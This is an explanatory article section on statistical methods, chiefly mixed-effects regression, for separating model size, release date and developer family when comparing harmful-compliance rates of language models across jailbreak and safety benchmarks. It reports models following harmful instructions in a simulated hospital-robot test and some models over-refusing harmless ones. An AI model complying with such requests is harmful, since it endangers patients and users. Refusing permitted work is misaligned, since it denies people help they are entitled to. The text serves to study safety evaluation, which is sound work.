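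DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss both came out in August 2025, but DeepSeek is many times larger, whether counting total or active parameters. Cisco also tested this pair, using the 20B version of gpt-oss. Its attacks succeeded against DeepSeek 12 percentage points more often with single messages and 40 points more often in conversation. Cisco and CAISI both found that gpt-oss complied less often, but DeepSeek's measured compliance ranged from 18% in Cisco's single-turn test to at least 95% under the jailbreaks CAISI used.

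Among the 2026 flagships, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 are the best matched, since CAISI ran both without added filters and their total sizes differ by a factor of about 1.3. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often than the American ones. CAISI shows these rates only as bars in a chart, without the numbers, and keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval for the gap or repeat the test.

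## Separating size, date and family by regression

Matched comparisons use very little of the data, because few models have a close match from another family. A regression can use every model. It estimates how the harmful compliance rate changes with parameter count and release date, then uses both to predict each model's rate. A family effect appears when one family's models tend to have higher or lower rates than predicted.

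### The mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model is a regression suited to data that come in groups, such as families. For language model i from family f, it has the form

rateᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × log(sizeᵢ) + b₂ × dateᵢ + u_f + eᵢ.

The slopes b₁ and b₂ are the same for every model. Because size enters as a logarithm, doubling the parameter count has the same effect at 1 billion parameters as at 35 billion. The family intercept u_f raises or lowers the predicted rate by the same amount for every model in a family, and the error eᵢ is the remaining difference for a single model, including luck in training. If size and date are measured from their averages, b₀ is the rate for a model of average size and date.

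An ordinary regression would estimate each family intercept separately. A mixed-effects model assumes that the intercepts come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the variance of that distribution, τ². If σ² is the variance of the errors, the share of the leftover variance that belongs to families is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points for the family intercepts and 15 points for the errors, the ICC is 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31. An ICC of zero means that, at a given size and date, two models from the same family are no more alike than two models from different families.

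The regression also pulls each family's estimated intercept towards zero (partial pooling). For a family of n models, the estimate is roughly the family's average deviation from its predicted rates multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). This stops a tester from reading too much into a family with only two models. But as *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) explains, the smaller the variance between groups, the more strongly their estimates move towards a common mean. If the estimated variance between families, τ², is zero, every family intercept becomes zero, however far apart the raw averages are.

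### A test with a simulated hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto fitted such a regression in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They tested 72 models, each controlling a robot in a simulated patient room. Every model received a description of the room and the robot's 11 skills, followed by one of 270 harmful instructions. The instructions came in nine groups of 30, including delaying an emergency response, stealing medical supplies and tampering with devices. One told the robot to give a patient the medication labelled for someone else. The model could reply with an action for the robot or refuse.

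OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged each exchange against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of instructions for which GPT-5.4 found at least one breach. Nakao and Takemoto turned reasoning off in every model except Google's Gemini Pro models, where it can't be turned off. They also gave each model 270 harmless instructions, and models with low violation rates did not refuse these noticeably more often (ρ = −0.099).

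The instructions were direct, undisguised requests, so the results don't cover jailbreaks. The scoring may also count a weak model's confusion as a violation. If the instruction is to ignore an alarm, a robot that does nothing has complied, even if the model failed to work out what to do. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions and still had a violation rate above 60%, which suggests poor comprehension as much as poor refusal training.

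The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Among the open-weight families, the 17 Llama models averaged 80.7%, Gemma 64.4% and Qwen 63.4%. Newer and larger open-weight models tended to have lower violation rates (ρ = −0.463 for release date and −0.357 for parameter count).

The regression covered 45 open-weight models from four families. Nakao and Takemoto measured size and date in standard deviations, so each slope is the change in the rate when a model is one standard deviation larger or newer than average.

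| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for a model of average size and date | 69.2% | 64.8% to 73.5% |
| Size, per standard deviation | −10.5 points | −15.4 to −5.5 |
| Release date, per standard deviation | −13.0 points | −17.6 to −8.5 |
| Family variance (τ²) | below 0.001 | not reported |
| Error variance (σ²) | 0.022 | not reported |
| Intraclass correlation | below 0.001 | not reported |

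A model one standard deviation above average in both size and release date has a predicted violation rate of 69.2 − 10.5 − 13.0 = 45.7%. The prediction for a model two standard deviations below average in both is 116%, which is impossible. To avoid this, Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a regression on the log-odds scale to all 12,150 individual replies. Each standard deviation of size multiplied the odds of a violation by about 0.54, and each standard deviation of release date multiplied them by about 0.50. The variance between families was again effectively zero.

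The error variance of 0.022 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. If size and date were uncorrelated in this sample, the two slopes together would account for a little over half of the variation between models. The rest would be specific to individual models, since the regression assigns none of it to families.

Nakao and Takemoto take this to mean that size and recency largely explain the differences between families. They add that, with only four families, the zero variance is "suggestive rather than conclusive". In the abstract they omit this caution and call size and release date the "primary determinants" of safety among open-weight models. Elsewhere they conclude nearly the opposite about size, suggesting that training data and alignment procedures matter more than size alone, since Llama models kept high violation rates even at 70B.

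### What a family variance of zero can hide

Four families are too few to estimate a variance well. Suppose there are four families of 11 models each, with the study's error variance of 0.022, which is 220 in squared percentage points. Chance differences between individual models give each family's average a variance of 220/11 = 20. Now suppose that, after adjusting for size and date, the four family averages are 64%, 67%, 70% and 73%. The variance of these four numbers is 15. The standard estimate subtracts the part that chance would produce:

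τ² = 15 − 20 = −5.

A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero. The best and worst families in this example are still 9 points apart. The 95% interval for a gap of that size between two such families runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the true difference could be large.

If the true family intercepts had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best and worst of four families would typically be about 10 points apart, but the estimated standard deviation would still be zero about 28% of the time. With a true standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate would be zero about 8% of the time. So the robot study is fairly good evidence against very large family effects among its four families, but weak evidence against moderate ones. These calculations are generous to the study because they assume families of equal size that overlap fully in parameter count and date.

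The 12,150 replies don't help much, because they come from the same four families. The study's intervals for size and date may also be too narrow, because the regression treats all 45 models as unrelated once the family variance is zero. The results table therefore lists 42 degrees of freedom (45 models minus three estimated coefficients).

*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) notes that standard methods can estimate the variance between groups as zero when there are very few groups. One remedy is Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior that specifies which variances are plausible before seeing the data. But some common priors strongly favour variances near zero, and others can give implausibly large ones when there are only about three groups. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019) adds that data carry less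 information about the groups' share of the variance when that share is small. With four model families, the prior would probably determine much of the result, so a tester should report results under several priors.

### Which models belong to a family

The regression left out families with fewer than two models. DeepSeek had only V3.2 in the study, so the four families must be Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. Mistral was not in the study. The zero variance therefore does not apply to Mistral or DeepSeek, although both often appear in safety rankings.

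Medical fine-tunes seem to count as family members. The study included 14 models that other groups had trained further on medical data, such as Med42 and OpenBioLLM, which are based on Llama 3. Removing DeepSeek V3.2 from the 46 open-weight models leaves exactly 45, so the fine-tunes must be in the regression. Meta released only seven text-only chat models in the three Llama generations tested, so other groups probably made at least ten of the 17 "Llama" models.

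Including the fine-tunes is reasonable for describing the models that hospitals might download, but harder to justify for judging Meta. Nakao and Takemoto compared each fine-tune with its parent and found a lower violation rate in seven of 14 pairs. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. These differences widen the scatter within a family, which raises σ² and makes a real difference between families harder to detect.

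Later training by another developer can change a model's safety results substantially. On OR-Bench, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a harmful compliance rate of 29.71% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and 0.16% for Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek probably built its model on a mathematics version of the same Qwen generation. Assigning the distilled model to Qwen makes that family look very inconsistent, while assigning it to DeepSeek creates a large gap between the two families. For a question about developers, it makes more sense to assign a model to whoever did its post-training.

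### Overlap between family and date

The newest Llama models in the robot study are from Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 are not included. The newest Qwen and Gemma models are from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both released in 2026. Apart from the medical fine-tunes, the only non-Llama models about as old as the Llama models are from Qwen2.5, released in the same month as Llama 3.2.

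The Llama average is about 17 points above Qwen's. A date slope of 13.0 points per standard deviation would account for that gap if the Llama models are about 1.3 standard deviations older on average, or somewhat less if they are also smaller. But the same data would also fit if Llama models comply more at any date and the other families have improved only a little. When the family variance is zero, the date slope mixes differences between families with changes within them, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

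A regression that estimates the family intercepts freely would use only the changes inside families, at a cost in precision. If family alone explains a share R² of the variation in release date, the standard error of the date slope grows by roughly a factor of

1 / √(1 − R²).

With an R² of 0.75, the standard error doubles. The wider confidence interval would more accurately reflect what the study can show about date.

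The trend over time seems to differ between families. Nakao and Takemoto observe that violation rates fell steadily with release date for Claude and GPT but weakly or unevenly for Gemini and Qwen. A regression with a single date slope for all families can't represent this difference.

### Studies that credit the family

Mazeika and colleagues found nearly the opposite in HarmBench, where attack success varied little with size within families and a great deal between them. HarmBench used disguised and optimised attacks, while the robot study used plain instructions, and size affects the two differently. Because HarmBench appeared in February 2024, most of the open-weight chat models it could include were released within about a year of each other. Release date therefore probably explains less of its family differences than it would in a study covering 2024 to 2026.

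*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also credits families, and it did test the claim statistically. It compared generations of Llama and Qwen with an analysis of variance, whose F statistic divides the variance between families by the variance within them. F was 3.42 for harmful compliance (p = 0.14) and 5.73 for refusing harmless requests (p = 0.07). The p-values fit a comparison of two families with three models each. An F statistic converts into an intraclass correlation through

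ICC = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n),

where n is the number of models per family. This gives about 0.45 for harmful compliance, far from the robot study's zero. But the 95% interval runs from zero to more than 0.99, so two families reveal almost nothing about the share. The analysis also made no adjustment for size or date.

The largest family share comes from a study of a different trait, moral robustness. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked 15 models from six families to play 100 characters and answer a moral psychology questionnaire. The models answered each question ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. Moral robustness is the inverse of the average standard deviation across repeats, so it is high when a model playing the same character keeps giving the same rating.

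Family accounted for 96.3% of the variation in the logarithm of moral robustness, and size had no visible effect. Dividing 15 models into six families would account for about 36% of the variation on average even if family made no difference, but random regrouping of the models almost never produced a share as high as 96.3% (p < 0.00002). Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on post-training.

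This doesn't settle the question for harmful compliance, because a model could rate moral statements very consistently and still help with a harmful request. The same study also measured moral susceptibility, which is how much a model's ratings change from one character to another. Family accounted for 53.9% of the variation in susceptibility, which was not reliably more than chance (p = 0.137). Family's share differed greatly between these two traits in the same 15 models, so neither result can be used to estimate its share for a third trait, such as harmful compliance.

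Family and date also overlap in this study. Five of the six families contribute two models each, mostly from one generation, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference between generations would look like a difference between developers. Most of the models are closed, so Costa and colleagues could only rank models by size within a series, which is a weak test for an effect of size.

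### When adjusting for date removes too much

A comparison can also adjust for too many variables. Epidemiologists call it over-adjustment when a researcher controls for something that carries part of the effect they want to measure. For example, a study of whether exercise prevents heart attacks shouldn't hold blood pressure constant, because exercise helps partly by lowering blood pressure.

Release date raises a similar problem because it reflects both changes from outside any one developer, such as published post-training methods, and the developer's own accumulated work, such as hiring a safety team or collecting better refusal data.

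In this made-up example, two developers release models of the same size.

| Year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80% | 80% |
| 2025 | 70% | no release |
| 2026 | 60% | no release |

A regression on date and family fits these numbers perfectly, with a slope of −10 points a year and no difference between the families. This result is correct if developer A merely adopted methods that developer B would also have used in a new model. But if developer A's own work produced the improvement, the regression wrongly attributes 20 points of it to release date. The four rates are the same in both cases, so only data on other developers' models from 2025 and 2026 could show whether the whole industry was improving.

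The robot study resembles this example, with Llama in the role of developer B. Nakao and Takemoto attribute the date effect to industry-wide progress in alignment methods and note that closed models also improved over time (ρ = −0.403), which supports some shared progress. But the uneven trends for Gemini and Qwen suggest that the developers did not all benefit equally, so part of the date slope may well be a family effect.

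How much to adjust depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to run today should not adjust for date, because a newer model's advantage is real whatever its source. Someone judging a developer's effort needs to compare its models with other developers' models from the same time. A tester could take each model's rate, subtract the average rate of other developers' similarly sized models released in the same half-year, and track how a family's gap changes over the years. This removes shared progress but keeps progress that only one developer made. The method needs models from several developers in each period, which the robot study lacks for early 2024.

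### A better regression

With few families, it is safer to estimate each family's intercept separately, as a fixed effect. This gives a gap between named families with an interval around it, and a variance estimate can't shrink that gap to zero. The estimates don't apply to families outside the study, but readers of a safety ranking usually want to know about the families in it.

Pal's template attacks provide a small example. The ten open-weight models came out within about a year of one another, so the regression can omit date. Fitting one size slope and two family intercepts to the log-odds of the three Qwen2.5 and three Llama models gives a slope of −0.55 per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count. After adjusting for size, Llama's intercept is only 0.05 higher than Qwen's, or about one percentage point when the rate is near 50%. The 95% interval for this difference extends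 about 20 points either way because the regression estimates three parameters from six models.

The same line gives an expected rate for each of the other four models. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the table shows the expected rate calculated from total parameters and then from active parameters.

| Model | Parameters counted (billions) | Expected rate | Observed rate | Difference (points) |
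|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 57.9% | 65.2% | +7.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 49.2% | 25.4% | −23.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 (total) | 19.7% | 41.0% | +21.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13 (active) | 33.1% | 41.0% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 (total) | 5.4% | 12.0% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 (active) | 21.8% | 12.0% | −9.8 |

Both mixture-of-experts models look safer for their size when only active parameters are counted. Phi stands out most, but even its gap is just within the line's uncertainty range, which is about 25 points either way near the middle of the scale. Pal ran the small models locally and the large ones through hosting companies, so the slope includes any effect of that difference.

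A better regression would also let the size slope differ between families (an interaction). In Pal's data, the two slopes are similar, −0.56 for Qwen and −0.52 for Llama. But the trend within either family may not be a straight line. Qwen's slope was about −0.32 between 0.5B and 7B, and −0.85 between 7B and 72B.

Size slopes differ much more in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which studies small detectors trained on a language model's internal activations to recognise things such as jailbreak attempts. Probe error fell with model size in every family, but the rate of decline varied about fourfold. An eightfold increase in size would cut the error by about 19% at the slope for Mistral's Ministral 3 and by about 57% at the slope for Qwen3.5. These slopes don't apply directly to harmful compliance, because detecting harmful content from activations is not the same as refusing it, but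 they make it risky to assume that all families benefit equally from size.

If the size slopes differ between families, the gap between two families depends on the size at which they are compared. A report would then have to give the gap at several sizes, such as 3B, 8B and 70B, instead of a single family effect. The slope should also be allowed to vary by kind of attack, since harmful compliance can fall with size for direct requests and rise for attacks that require more comprehension.

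Prompt-level data make such a regression possible. Each row records whether one model complied with one prompt, and the regression becomes

logit P(model i complies with prompt j) = b₀ + (b₁ + d_f) × log(sizeᵢ) + b₂ × dateᵢ + a_f + mᵢ + vⱼ.

The term a_f is the family's fixed effect, and d_f is its adjustment to the size slope. The term mᵢ covers anything else specific to one model. Without it, the regression would count 270 replies from one model as 270 independent pieces of evidence about its family. The term vⱼ is each prompt's difficulty. Nakao and Takemoto's regression on individual replies included a term for each model but, as they describe it, none for each prompt.

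*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in different languages and formats, used a similar structure. It gave each of its 363 prompts and 18 human raters a separate intercept, which allows for some prompts being harder to refuse and some raters being stricter. A tester could also give each of several automatic judges its own intercept. Because judges make different errors on small and large models, each judge would need its own size slope as well. A sample of human labels would have to anchor the scale.

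Adding families would improve the variance estimate most. Even with unlimited models per family, the standard error of a variance estimated from k families is roughly √(2/(k − 1)) times the variance, which is 82% for four families and 38% for 15. In the earlier example with a true standard deviation of 5 points, going from four families of 11 models to 15 would cut the chance of a false zero from about 28% to about 4%. But that would take 165 models, more than twice as many as the robot study tested.

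Reusing existing results would take less work. The small-model test by Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on dozens of models from 15 families, and the models' sizes and release dates are public. A regression on those results would cover only models of up to 5 billion parameters, and many families have only a few models, so it would still estimate the variance imprecisely. But it would include Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi models from overlapping periods, which the robot study mostly lacks.
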